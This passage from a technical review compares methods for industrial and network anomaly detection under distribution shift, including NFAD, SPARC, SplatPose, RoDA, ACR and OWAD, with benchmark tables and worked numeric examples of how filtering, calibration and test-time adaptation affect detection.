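This share is 37% to 48% for defective patches on the vision transformers tested, and nearly the same for normal patches. A random subspace of the same size would contain 32/768, or 4.2%. The table gives percentages for the DINOv3 teacher, and its last column shows the share for the difference between the average defective residual and the average normal one.

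| Images | Defective patches | Normal patches | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S | 42.0 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| MVTec AD | 46.5 | 39.2 | 64.2 |
| VisA | 36.5 | 31.5 | 48.5 |

The result doesn't depend on the student, since residuals measured from the nearest normal patch show it too. The overlap is smaller in WideResNet-50, an older convolutional network, at 18.5% for both kinds of patch compared with 4.8% by chance. It also varies between products, with the share for the average difference at 82% for metal grids and 34% for one type of circuit board.

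The comparison with chance makes the overlap look more remarkable than it probably is. Features of real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and a change of light is likely to move them along the same dominant directions as most other changes. Almost any difference between two patches would then overlap with $V$ more than with a random subspace. The comparison between defective and normal patches is more informative, because it shows that the direction of a residual is of little use for telling whether a change of light or a defect caused it.

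### Does the filter weaken defects and normal variation equally?

*NFAD* argues that the overlap does little harm because the filter shrinks defective and normal residuals by similar fractions, which preserves the contrast between them. The measurements on AeBAD-S, the aero-engine blades, can be used to check this, with contrast defined as the root-mean-square residual of defective patches divided by that of normal ones.

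| Condition | Normal residual, before | After | Energy removed | Contrast, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.426 | 0.331 | 39.5% | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| Background | 0.526 | 0.364 | 52.2% | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| Illumination | 0.511 | 0.383 | 43.8% | 1.85 | 1.81 |
| View | 0.467 | 0.363 | 39.4% | 1.91 | 1.84 |

The claim is roughly correct. Contrast changes by 2% to 5% and falls in three of the four conditions. On MVTec AD, defective patches have a larger share of their energy in the nuisance subspace than normal patches do, and the average shares imply a loss of about 6%.

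If filtering barely changes contrast, the table suggests that its benefit comes from changing the level of normal residuals. Before filtering, normal patches with a new background have residuals 23% larger than those recorded under training conditions, and filtering cuts this excess to 10%. For new illumination, the excess falls only from 20% to 16%, and for a new view it stays at 10%. The filter therefore makes scores more comparable between images with different amounts of nuisance, with a large effect for background, a modest one for illumination and none for viewpoint.

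These are averages over many patches, so they can hide defects that lie almost entirely in the nuisance subspace. A likely example is a scorch mark that darkens the metal much as a weak lamp would. *NFAD* doesn't break the contrast down by type of defect.

### Why marking the defect takes a gentler filter

A detector can flag an image when only a few patches of the defect stand out, but marking the whole defect requires every defective patch, including the faint ones at the edge, to score higher than the normal surface around it. A filter that removes slightly more from defective patches than from normal ones can erase the faint patches first.

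For marking, NFAD therefore also relies on shifts being spread across the image and defects being local. *NFAD* scores each nuisance direction by how much of its variation in ordinary normal images is variation between whole images:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of the image averages}}{\text{variance over all patches}}.$$

A direction with $\rho$ near 1 rises or falls across the whole image at once, while one with $\rho$ near 0 varies from patch to patch. The filter for marking does not change the quarter of directions with the lowest $\rho$.

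It also weakens the filter when the anomaly map is already concentrated. With $e_p$ as the unfiltered anomaly score at patch $p$ and $P$ as the number of patches, the spread of the map is

$$\phi=\frac{\left(\sum_p e_p\right)^2}{P\sum_p e_p^2}.$$

For four patches with scores (1, 1, 1, 1), $\phi$ is 16/16 = 1, and for (4, 0, 0, 0) it is 16/64 = 0.25. If the median $\phi$ over the training images were 0.5, NFAD would apply the filter at full strength to the even map and half strength to the concentrated one.

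The gain from this refinement is small. On AeBAD-S, the full filter raises AU-PRO from 89.4% to 90.6%, and the gentler one leaves it at 90.6% but adds half a point to pixel AUROC. On MVTec AD, the gentler filter lowers AU-PRO from 92.5% to 92.1%. Doubling the number of directions from 16 to 32 per kind of alteration gives better evidence that the two tasks conflict, since it raises image AUROC on AeBAD-S from 91.0% to 91.4% but lowers AU-PRO from 90.8% to 90.0%.

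### How much the filter gains

*NFAD* tests the same detector without a filter, with a filter built from the directions in which normal features vary most, and with the filter built from altered images. Values are image AUROC in per cent.

| Version | AeBAD-S | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 86.7 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Filter from ordinary variation | 90.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Filter from altered images | 91.0 | 99.0 | 98.9 |

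On AeBAD-S, 3.8 points of the 4.3-point gain come from a filter that uses no images with altered lighting or backgrounds. The altered images add the other half point, which is larger than the standard deviation between training runs (0.15 points). However, the 91.0% result is the best of five runs.

Two other filters select directions by how strongly nuisance moves them relative to ordinary variation. This should isolate nuisance better, but they reach only 89.2% and 87.4%. These results also suggest that much of the benefit may come from discarding directions in which normal features vary a lot for any reason. That would fit the toy model of Reiss and colleagues, where irrelevant variation obscures the attribute that matters.

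The complete detector scores 90.6% under the training conditions, 95.6% with a new background, 91.7% under new illumination and 86.0% from a new view. It scores higher with a new background than under the training conditions, so the four sets of images must differ in difficulty, and the scores don't measure robustness directly. Unfiltered scores for each condition would show where the filter helps, but *NFAD* reports only their average. Viewpoint is the only change that *NFAD*'s alterations don't imitate. The 86.0% may come more from the underlying detector than from the filter, because filtering did not bring the residuals from new views closer to the usual level.

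The filter also helps against some corruptions that NFAD did not imitate. These are results on VisA at severity 3, again as image AUROC in per cent:

| Corruption | No filter | With filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 71.0 | 75.6 | 4.7 |
| Brightness | 86.2 | 87.6 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.6 | 85.1 | 4.5 |
| Defocus blur | 94.7 | 95.7 | 1.0 |

*NFAD* counts noise and blur as unmodelled shifts, but noise is partly modelled because one of the replacement backgrounds in step 2 consists of random noise. Blur is therefore a better test of an unmodelled shift, and the gain on it is only one point. Even the largest gains recover less than half of the performance lost to strong contrast changes.

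How much the filter helps depends heavily on the detector, so a factory can't assume it will improve the one it already runs. The filter raised AUROC on AeBAD-S with each of seven other pretrained teachers in place of DINOv3, by 20 points for the related network DINOv2 and by 0.3 for the original DINO. When *NFAD* added the filter to existing detectors, RD4AD gained at most 1.8 points and PatchCore at most 1.5. Removing too many directions made PatchCore worse than it was without the filter. UniAD fell from 56.0% to 51.9% with the largest filter, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between one model for all products and a filter estimated for a single product.

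### Looking for the shift inside one test image

NFAD requires guessing in advance what the new conditions will look like, whereas two related methods estimate the shift from real images of those conditions.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Assumption about the shift |
|---|---|---|
| NFAD | Altered copies of training images | It moves features in the same directions as the alterations |
| ShiftSplit-AD | The test image itself | It affects many patches in a similar way, while defects affect few |
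| SPARC | Up to eight normal images from the new conditions | It varies between those images, in a few directions at each position |

*ShiftSplit-AD* uses a memory bank of DINOv2 features. For each of the 256 patches in a test image, it subtracts the nearest stored normal vector, and it stacks the resulting residuals as the rows of a matrix $R$. It then looks for two matrices that roughly add up to $R$:

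$$\min_{L,S}\ \tfrac12\|R-L-S\|_F^2+\lambda_L\|L\|_*+\lambda_S\sum_{i}\|S_i\|.$$

The first term keeps $L+S$ close to $R$. The second, the sum of $L$'s singular values, is small when $L$'s rows are all combinations of a few patterns, as they would be if a lamp moved every patch in much the same direction. The third adds up the lengths of the rows of $S$, which pushes the rows for many patches to zero. The algorithm updates $L$ and $S$ in turn, 20 times. Each update of $S$ shortens every row of $R-L$ by $\lambda_S=8$, so a row of length 20 shrinks to 12 and a row of length 6 becomes zero. The image's score is the average length of the five longest rows of $S$.

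On AeBAD-S, this raises AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%, with all the conditions pooled, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The effect differs sharply between types of defect:

| Defect | Whole residual | $S$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 53.6 | 66.1 |
| Fracture | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Groove | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Breakdown | 88.9 | 78.0 |

Breakdown defects were the easiest to detect before the split. Perhaps they change many patches coherently, so much of their signal ends up in $L$.

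*ShiftSplit-AD* also used bottles from MVTec AD to test the assumption that shifts are simpler in structure than defects. Describing 90% of the residual energy took an average of 48 patterns for normal bottles with added noise but only 43 for defective ones, the opposite of what the assumption implies. The noisy bottles did have more affected patches, as expected, but the gap was modest. Covering 80% of the energy took 174 patches in the noisy bottles and 142 in the defective ones.

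For bottles, the author set a threshold that rejected 5% of clean normal images, then added noise to the normal images. The detector rejected every noisy normal image when it used the whole residual, but only 5% when it used $S$ alone. Few papers report false alarms at a fixed threshold. However, the author also chose the method's settings on bottles, and the detector became much worse at marking defects, with pixel AUROC falling from 98.2% to 89.6%.

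The gain did not carry over to cables, hazelnuts, metal nuts and wood. On unaltered images of these products, scoring $S$ alone lowered average AUROC from 98.9% to 91.3%. Adding noise barely affected the whole residual, which still reached 98.8%, but $S$ alone fell to 89.3%. A weighted mixture of $L$ and $S$ raised the average on unaltered images back to 97.4%, but lost some of the gain on AeBAD-S, scoring 70.8%. An operator would need to know beforehand whether a shift harms detection enough to justify splitting the residual.

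### Calibrating on a few good parts

SPARC asks for a little more information. Someone has to check up to eight items from the new conditions and confirm that they are normal. *SPARC* then treats each position in the image separately. At one position, let $\mu$ be the average feature vector of the $k$ calibration images, and let the columns of $V$ span all the directions in which those images differ from $\mu$. There are at most $k-1$ such directions. The corrected feature is

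$$f'=f-VV^{\top}(f-\mu).$$

SPARC applies the same correction to the stored training features and rebuilds the detector's reference from them. It doesn't change any weights.

The formula resembles NFAD's, but $V$ now contains whatever varies among a few good parts, so SPARC doesn't remove a change that is identical in all of them. Suppose the stored normal feature at one position is (1, 2), and a new lamp raises the first number to 5. Two calibration images taken under that lamp might give (5, 1) and (5, 3). Only the second number differs, so SPARC sets it to the average, 2, and leaves the first number at 5. A sound bracket then stays 4 units from the stored feature, no matter how carefully the operator checked the calibration images.

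Now suppose the two calibration images come from different lamps and give (1, 2) and (5, 2). SPARC removes the variation in the first number, so a test image from a third lamp that gives (7, 2) matches the stored feature, because both become (3, 2). SPARC would still detect a scratch that adds 3 to the second number, but it would miss a stain that changes only the first.

The results below are image-level AUROC in per cent, obtained with eight calibration images. PaDiM models the normal features at each position with a Gaussian distribution, AnomalyDINO compares DINOv2 patches with stored ones, and SubspaceAD measures how far features lie from a subspace fitted to normal features.

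| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | With SPARC | AeBAD-S | With SPARC | VisA | With SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.1 | 66.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PaDiM | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 95.3 | 93.7 |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9 | 85.8 | 73.6 | 88.1 | 98.1 | 98.2 |

The gains are large on MVTec AD 2 but mostly small on AeBAD-S. The example with two lamps suggests a reason. In MVTec AD 2, *SPARC* draws its calibration images from test sets that mix several lighting conditions, so it can remove the differences in lighting between those images. In AeBAD-S, it calibrates each condition separately, so it can't remove a change shared by all the images in that condition. This explanation can't be complete, because SubspaceAD gains 14.5 points on AeBAD-S.

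The calibration images may also inflate the results on MVTec AD 2, because an item used for calibration can reappear in the evaluation under different lighting. This overlap affects only normal items and lowers their anomaly scores relative to those of defective items. When *SPARC* excluded every photograph of the calibration items from the evaluation, detection gains were smaller but still positive for most of the affected detectors. Results for marking defects were mixed.

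SPARC locates defects only slightly better than the uncorrected detectors. On MVTec AD 2, it raises PatchCore's AU-PRO at the strict limit of 5% from 19.0% to 20.4%. A simpler correction blends the network's stored normalisation statistics with those of the eight calibration images. On three detectors, this correction improved AU-PRO on the shifted datasets by 4.0 points at the looser limit of 30%, compared with 3.4 for SPARC. But it raised image AUROC by only 1.5 points, while SPARC raised it by 12.9.

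The choice of what to remove matters more for some detectors than for others. Across all four datasets in the study, subtracting only the calibration average at each position raises PatchCore's AUROC from 82.4% to 86.4%, while SPARC raises it to 87.3%. The same subtraction lowers AnomalyDINO's AUROC from 85.5% to 64.1%, while SPARC raises it to 87.9%.

The correction helps less as more defective items are mistakenly included in the calibration images. With one defective item among the eight, PatchCore's gain on MVTec AD 2 shrinks from 14.8 to 11.7 points. With three, the gain is 2.6 points, and with four, PatchCore performs worse than it does without the correction.

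### Rendering a normal item in the same pose

SPARC also assumes that each image position always shows the same part of the product. If a bracket arrives upside down, the position that held a screw hole may now hold an edge, so no correction at that position makes sense. A detector can avoid this problem by estimating the item's pose and comparing the item with a normal one in the same pose.

*PAD* (2023) defines this task as pose-agnostic anomaly detection. The training set consists of normal images from many angles, each labelled with its camera pose, but the test images have no pose labels. Its dataset, MAD, contains computer renderings of 20 LEGO toys, with 210 training views of each. The defects are missing bricks, discoloured areas and excess material.

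The paper's own method, OmniposeAD, trains a neural radiance field on the normal views, a network that predicts the colour and density at any point in space and can therefore render the toy from any angle. For a test image, the method finds the training view with the most matching details and takes its camera pose as a first guess. It then adjusts the pose until the rendered image resembles the test image. Because the network was trained only on normal toys, a brick missing from the test image should still appear in the rendering. The differences between the two images' features form the anomaly map.

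Rendering with a radiance field is slow, and the method has to do it at every adjustment of the pose. Kruse, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *SplatPose & Detect*, replaced the radiance field with a cloud of small coloured 3D blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting that renders much faster. Their method, SplatPose, keeps the camera fixed at the first guess and moves the whole cloud. Let $I_q$ be the test image and $I$ the rendered one. SplatPose looks for the rotation and translation that minimise

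$$0.8\,\|I-I_q\|_1+0.2\,\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(I,I_q)\big),$$

where the first term is the average difference in pixel values and SSIM measures similarity in local structure. Gradients pass through the renderer to the rotation and translation, and 175 steps usually suffice. In a test on training views with known poses, this reduced the average error in rotation from about 9 degrees to 2.

| Measure on MAD | PatchCore | OmniposeAD | SplatPose |
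|---|---|---|---|
| Image AUROC | 78.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
| AU-PRO | 83.7 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Training time per toy | – | 4 h 34 min | 4 min 54 s |
| Time per test image | – | 66 s | 5 s |

Modelling the pose raises image AUROC by about 15 points over PatchCore, the best of the detectors that ignore pose. The times per image exclude the search for the first guess, which compares the test image with every training view and is the same for both methods. Five seconds is still about a hundred times as long as GNL or FiCo takes. Using only 25 steps cuts the time to about a second per image, but AUROC drops to 61%.

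SplatPose also depends on having enough training views. It reaches 92.2% with 60% of the training views, but falls to 77.6% with 20%, or 42 views per toy, which is slightly below PatchCore with the full set. The training views in MAD surround each toy evenly, so every test pose has training views nearby. Engine inspectors working through boreholes may have no such evenly spaced set.

The MAD results come from rigid toys under simulated light, and Kruse and colleagues leave the gap to real images for future work. Rotating and moving the cloud can't reproduce a cable that bends or a bag that creases. SplatPose also gives each blob a colour that stays the same from every angle, which saves computation and works for matt surfaces. On a polished bracket, highlights move as the camera moves, so the rendering would lack them and the detector could flag them as defects. A new lamp would cause the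 same problem, because the rendered reference keeps the lighting of the training images.

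## Can a detector adapt to new conditions without accepting anomalies as normal?

Soon after a factory replaces a lamp, it has thousands of photographs from which a detector could learn how good parts look under the new light. SPARC needs someone to confirm that each image it uses shows a normal item. Adapting to unchecked photographs would avoid this work, but some of them may show defects, which the detector could then learn to accept as normal.

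### What contamination does to a simple correction

A detector might reduce each item to one number and score it by its distance from 0, where the normal training items lie. If normal items sit at 4 and anomalies at 14 under a new lamp, a threshold of 2 rejects everything. A simple correction is to subtract the average of a batch of new items from each item's number.

If 10% of the batch is anomalous, the average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. Subtracting this average puts normal items at −1 and anomalies at 9, and the old threshold works again. If half the batch is anomalous, the average is 9, which puts normal items at −5 and anomalies at 5, equally far from the centre.

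| Share of anomalies | Batch average | Normal items after correction | Anomalies after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | −1 | 9 |
| 30% | 7 | −3 | 7 |
| 50% | 9 | −5 | 5 |
| 70% | 11 | −7 | 3 |

If a share $p$ of items are anomalies, normal items score $10p$ and anomalies score $10(1-p)$. Anomalies still score higher than normal items while $p$ is below 50%, but the threshold of 2 rejects normal items once $p$ exceeds 20%.

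Subtracting the median would work better here. The median stays at 4 as long as fewer than half the items are anomalous, so normal items end up at exactly 0. If more than half are anomalous, the median jumps to 14, and the detector accepts every anomaly and rejects every normal item.

Both corrections leave normal items and anomalies 10 units apart. Changing a network's weights during adaptation can do more damage, because the network may learn to give both kinds of item the same features.

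### Matching patches by optimal transport

Liao and colleagues designed robust distribution alignment (RoDA) to adapt a memory-bank detector to unlabelled images that may contain defects. It works in six steps:

1. Store the features of normal patches from the original conditions, as PatchCore does.
2. Take a small batch of images from the new conditions and alter them, for example by rotating them in steps of 90 degrees.
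3. Measure the distance $C_{ij}$ from each new patch $i$ to each stored vector $j$.
4. Match the new patches to the stored vectors by optimal transport.
5. Keep only the strongest matches.
6. Adjust the network to bring the matched pairs closer together, then repeat with the next batch. Only the scale and offset settings of its batch normalisation layers change.

Optimal transport treats the new patches as equal piles of sand and the stored vectors as equal holes, and looks for the cheapest way to fill all the holes. The cost of each move is the amount of sand times the distance. For $N$ patches and $M$ stored vectors, the problem is

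$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\qquad \sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\frac1M,$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount that patch $i$ sends to vector $j$. The requirement to fill every hole prevents all the patches from crowding onto a few stored vectors. Since the exact solution is slow to compute, RoDA uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, a faster approximation that favours spreading the sand more evenly.

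A defective patch has to send its sand somewhere too, and pulling it towards a normal vector would make the defect harder to detect. Step 5 is meant to prevent this. In an invented example, five patches have 20 units each and two stored vectors take 50 each:

| New patch | Sent to vector 1 | Sent to vector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 19 | 1 |
| Normal B | 17 | 3 |
| Normal C | 3 | 17 |
| Normal D | 1 | 19 |
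| Defective | 10 | 10 |

The defective patch resembles neither vector, so its weight is split evenly between them. If a match counts only when each side is the other's strongest match, A stays matched to vector 1 and D to vector 2. The defective patch is excluded, but so are two normal patches.

The formula in the paper is looser. It keeps a match if either side is the other's strongest partner, which would give every patch at least one match. But Liao and colleagues report that many defective patches had no match, so their code probably uses a stricter rule.

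### How much robust alignment gains

The table gives image AUROC in per cent on MVTec AD with corruptions at the highest severity. TTAC and TTT++ are adaptation methods developed for classification that Liao and colleagues added to PatchCore. Both fit Gaussian distributions to the old and new features and bring the distributions closer together, even when the new features include anomalies.

| Method | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Average |
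|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, no adaptation | 80.2 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 60.9 | 81.1 |
| With TTAC | 59.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 63.6 |
| With TTT++ | 84.1 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
| GNL | 83.3 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Optimal transport, all matches | 82.5 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Optimal transport, strongest matches | 84.4 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 76.6 | 87.5 |
| Full RoDA, with altered images | 87.9 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 91.3 |

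TTAC makes PatchCore much worse, so adapting a detector can be worse than leaving it alone. TTAC doesn't exclude anomalies from the data it adapts to, but that can't be the whole reason, because TTT++ doesn't exclude them either and gains almost five points.

Keeping only the strongest matches adds 1.2 points, and altering the images adds another 3.8. Liao and colleagues argue that the alterations help by diluting the influence of anomalies. In one comparison with 376 defective patches, 176 had a match without the alterations and 61 had one with them. Adding unaltered copies of the images also reduced the number of matched defective patches, to 114, but left average AUROC unchanged at 87.5%. The variety in the altered images may therefore matter more than excluding defects.

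RoDA also raises PatchCore's average on RealIAD from 62.3% to 71.0%. This is still far below the 90.4% that PatchCore reaches on unaltered images. On 3D scans with added noise, adaptation raises the average over ten objects from 66.5% to 80.7%, but lowers the results for rope and tyres by more than four points each.

Adapting on 80% of the shifted images instead of 20% raises the average on MVTec AD by only about a point. The main experiments don't vary the share of defective images, so they don't show how much contamination RoDA tolerates. RoDA gets some protection from working with patches, because most patches in a photograph of a scratched bracket are normal. A fault that discolours the whole surface removes this protection.

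### Using the test batch to define normal

RoDA still compares new items with a memory bank from the old conditions. Batch-level detection instead treats whatever most items in the test batch have in common as normal. For example, a photograph of a cat counts as normal in a batch of cats but as anomalous in a batch of dogs.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization*, begin with a version that needs no training. It subtracts the batch mean $\mu$ from each feature, divides by the batch standard deviation $\sigma$, and scores item $i$ by

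$$s(x_i)=\left\|\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|^2.$$

In the example with 10% anomalies, $\mu=5$ and $\sigma=3$, so normal items score about 0.11 and anomalies score 9. The lamp's effect cancels because adding a constant to every item leaves the scores unchanged. With 50% anomalies, normal items and anomalies both score 1.

Raw features rarely separate this neatly, so Li and colleagues' method, Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR), trains a network that applies the same standardisation to its features at several depths. Each training batch comes mainly from one collection, such as one hospital's images, and the network learns to map most of every batch to the same centre. About 20% of the batch comes from other collections, and the network learns to give these items high anomaly scores. At test time, the weights stay fixed and only the batch statistics change.

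ACR's performance is fairly stable as contamination increases when it uses Deep SVDD's distance as the score. On noisy photographs from CIFAR-100, AUROC falls only from 87.7% to 85.6% as the share of anomalies rises from 1% to 20%. On medical images of organs, it falls from 79.0% to 76.3% as the share rises from 1% to 10%. A detector based on CLIP reaches about 82% on the photographs but only 52% on the organs.

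ACR can also inspect products that were not in its training data. After training on 14 of the 15 MVTec AD products, it reaches an average image AUROC of 85.8% on the remaining one. RD4AD reaches 98.5% on the same benchmark but needs normal images of each product.

### When anomalies are the majority

Li and colleagues defend the assumption that most items are normal with a probability bound. If a share $p<1/2$ of all items is anomalous and a batch contains $B$ items drawn at random, the chance that at least half the batch is anomalous is at most

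$$e^{-2B(1/2-p)^2}.$$

For 20 items and $p=10\%$, this is about 0.2%. For $p=40\%$, the bound is 67% with 20 items and about 2% with 200.

The bound requires random batches, but faults on a production line often come in runs. When a drill bit breaks, every bracket drilled afterward may have the same damaged hole. A batch from the next hour could be almost entirely defective, even if the yearly defect rate is 1%. A batch-level detector would treat the damage as normal and flag any good brackets in the batch. Mixing brackets from different hours reduces this risk but delays the alarm, and some of the earlier brackets may come from before the lamp change.

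### Ten years of network traffic

A network's normal traffic changes as its users change and its software is updated. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for such changes, built from ten years of traffic at Kyoto University. The records come from 348 honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers, and describe each connection by 14 features, such as its duration and type of service.

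The detectors train on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010. The tests use separate data from those same years, as well as data from 2011 to 2013 and from 2014 to 2015. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the years in each period.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| Isolation forest | 86.1 | 75.3 | 27.2 |
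| COPOD | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |

Local outlier factor, isolation forest and COPOD are older statistical detectors. The BERT detector uses a language-model architecture to predict a connection's hidden features from its visible ones.

By 2014, most of these detectors rank attacks as more normal than legitimate traffic. Dragoi and colleagues measured distances between the yearly datasets and found that late attacks resemble the normal traffic of the training years, while late normal traffic differs greatly from it. They suggest that one cause is the rise in DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to attackers who deliberately imitate normal traffic. Both explanations may be true, but the rise in DNS traffic was measured, while Li and colleagues give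 no direct evidence of imitation.

The drift is also less gradual than the ten-year span suggests. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, found sharp changes in 2011 and 2014, with fairly slow change between them. UDP, a basic internet protocol, accounted for about 1% of connections until 2010, below 0.2% until 2013, and over 85% after that. Much of the failure in the last column may therefore come from one abrupt change.

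Dragoi and colleagues also tested ways to update the BERT detector year by year during the training period. The best method, distillation, trains a new model on the current year's data while also teaching it to imitate the previous model's predictions. Distillation raised AUROC by about three points on average over retraining on the accumulated data, a small gain compared with the losses in the table.

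ACR does better on the traffic from 2014 and 2015. When each training year is treated as a separate collection and 1% of the test data is anomalous, the Deep SVDD version of ACR reaches 62.0%, compared with 34.6% for ordinary Deep SVDD. With 20% anomalies, the ACR version reaches 59.1%.

These results depend on Li and colleagues having reduced the share of attacks from 89.5% in the original honeypot records to between 1% and 20%. With 89.5% anomalies, the simple correction above would put normal items at −8.95 and anomalies at 1.05, so ACR's results apply to networks where most traffic is legitimate.

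### Asking an analyst about selected samples

Han and colleagues argue that labels are unavoidable, because without them nothing distinguishes a shift in normality from a real anomaly. Their framework, OWAD, reduces the number of samples that an analyst has to check. It compares samples already known to be normal with newly collected ones:

1. **Calibrate the scores.** OWAD replaces each output with its rank among known normal samples. If four normal samples have confidence values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, they become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. This spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together.
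2. **Test for a shift.** OWAD measures the difference between the old and new distributions of calibrated scores. It then shuffles the old and new samples many times and counts how often a random division differs as much as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of cases, OWAD reports a shift.
3. **Select samples for checking.** OWAD tries to reproduce the new distribution with as many old samples and as few new ones as possible. An analyst checks the selected new samples and removes any anomalies.
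4. **Update the detector.** The detector trains on the selected old samples and the approved new ones.

Suppose eight of ten old samples have low scores and two have middling ones, while five of ten new samples have low scores and five have high ones. Combining five of the old low-scoring samples with the five new high-scoring ones reproduces the new distribution, so the analyst checks only those five new samples instead of all ten. The two middling samples are left out, which indicates that the old behaviour they represent has disappeared.

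Training only on the selected samples could make the detector forget other normal behaviour that is still valid. OWAD therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

$$L'=L+\lambda\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i^{*}-\theta_i)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight before the update and $\theta_i^{*}$ is the same weight after it. $\Omega_i$ is large when the weight strongly affects the detector's outputs on old samples that still fit the new distribution, so weights that matter mainly for outdated behaviour can change more freely.

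### What the labels cost and gain

Han and colleagues found that checking 10% of the new samples, or 5,000 connections a year, was enough for the Kyoto traffic. For login records from a corporate network, 5% was enough. Logs from a supercomputer required 30%, but many entries were identical, so the first update needed fewer than a thousand checks.

The table shows results on the supercomputer logs after one update with at most 30% of the samples labelled. UNLEARN learns from a detector's past mistakes, and TRANSCENDENT, adapted here from classification, selects samples that seem to have drifted.

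| Method | False alarms, period 1 | Misses, period 1 | False alarms, period 3 | Misses, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 105 | 7,369 | 26 |
| TRANSCENDENT | 1,508 | 552 | 3,237 | 106 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

In period 1, TRANSCENDENT reduces false alarms almost as much as OWAD but misses four times as many anomalies as the original detector. Counting only false alarms would therefore make the two methods look almost equally effective. Han and colleagues write that only OWAD reduces both false alarms and missed anomalies, but retraining also reduces both in period 3. It removes only 6% of the false alarms, however, compared with OWAD's 62%.

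On the same logs, updating OWAD in period 1 gave an F1 score of about 65% in period 3, while waiting until period 2 gave less than 45%. Some competing methods did better than OWAD when nearly every sample had a label.

Han and colleagues also tested OWAD on logs from a Chinese electricity company. These are the false alarms for three devices:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
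|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed 91% of the false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. The table doesn't include missed attacks, so it can't show whether the update also made the detector miss more attacks.

### Methods that choose their own training samples

Some recent methods try to adapt without the analyst. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents RTTAD, a method for tabular data. It uses the trained detector's scores to select test samples that are very likely normal or very likely anomalous, and leaves out uncertain ones. It then updates the detector to improve its reconstruction of the likely normal samples and hinder its reconstruction of the likely anomalies. Huang and colleagues report that RTTAD had the best overall results on 15 datasets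 with artificial shifts.

Updating a detector on the samples it scores lowest, treating them as normal, works only if the old scores still rank samples roughly correctly. On the Kyoto traffic from 2014 and 2015, most detectors gave attacks lower scores than normal connections. The lowest-scoring samples would then include a disproportionate share of attacks, and updating on them would reinforce the error.

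*CANDI* (2026) applies selective updating to time series from several sensors. It selects test samples by false positive mining and trains small added modules on them while keeping the original network frozen. Freezing the network preserves what it has already learned, but the added modules can still learn from a wrongly selected anomaly.

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) addresses detectors whose training data included anomalies. Its method, EPHAD, adjusts the detector's outputs using evidence gathered at test time, without changing the detector. This might help after a detector has been updated on data containing anomalies, but Huang and colleagues object that such adjustments may not correct a detector that never learned normal behaviour well.

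### Who decides that a change is harmless?

The electricity company's logs show how hard this decision can be. In slides about the work, Han and colleagues trace the shift to an error in a file-transfer service after a system update and restart in January 2022. This error can't explain the false alarms in week 9, which fell in December. The logs recorded heavier network traffic on some devices and a new service that kept launching. Alarms about these changes are false to a security analyst looking for attacks, but useful to the engineer responsible for the file-transfer service because they are signs of a real fault. A detector that accepts the changes as normal may also accept an intrusion that leaves similar traces.

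Han and colleagues recommend checking for shifts regularly and after events such as system updates. A known event makes it easier to decide whether to accept a shift as normal. If brackets start to look bluer on the day an electrician replaces the lamp, the lamp is the likely cause. A change without a known event deserves more suspicion, especially if it is slow.

Suppose a worn drill moves a measurement by 0.5 every week, and the alarm threshold is 2. One detector keeps its centre at 0, and another moves its centre halfway towards the latest measurement after each week's check.

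| Week | Measurement | Score with a fixed centre | Score with a moving centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 52 | 26 | 26 | 1.00 |

The fixed detector raises an alarm in week 5, but the moving one never does because its centre follows about one unit behind the fault. An attacker could exploit this by changing traffic gradually until an attack looked normal. Liao, Li, Han and their colleagues don't test their methods against this kind of manipulation.

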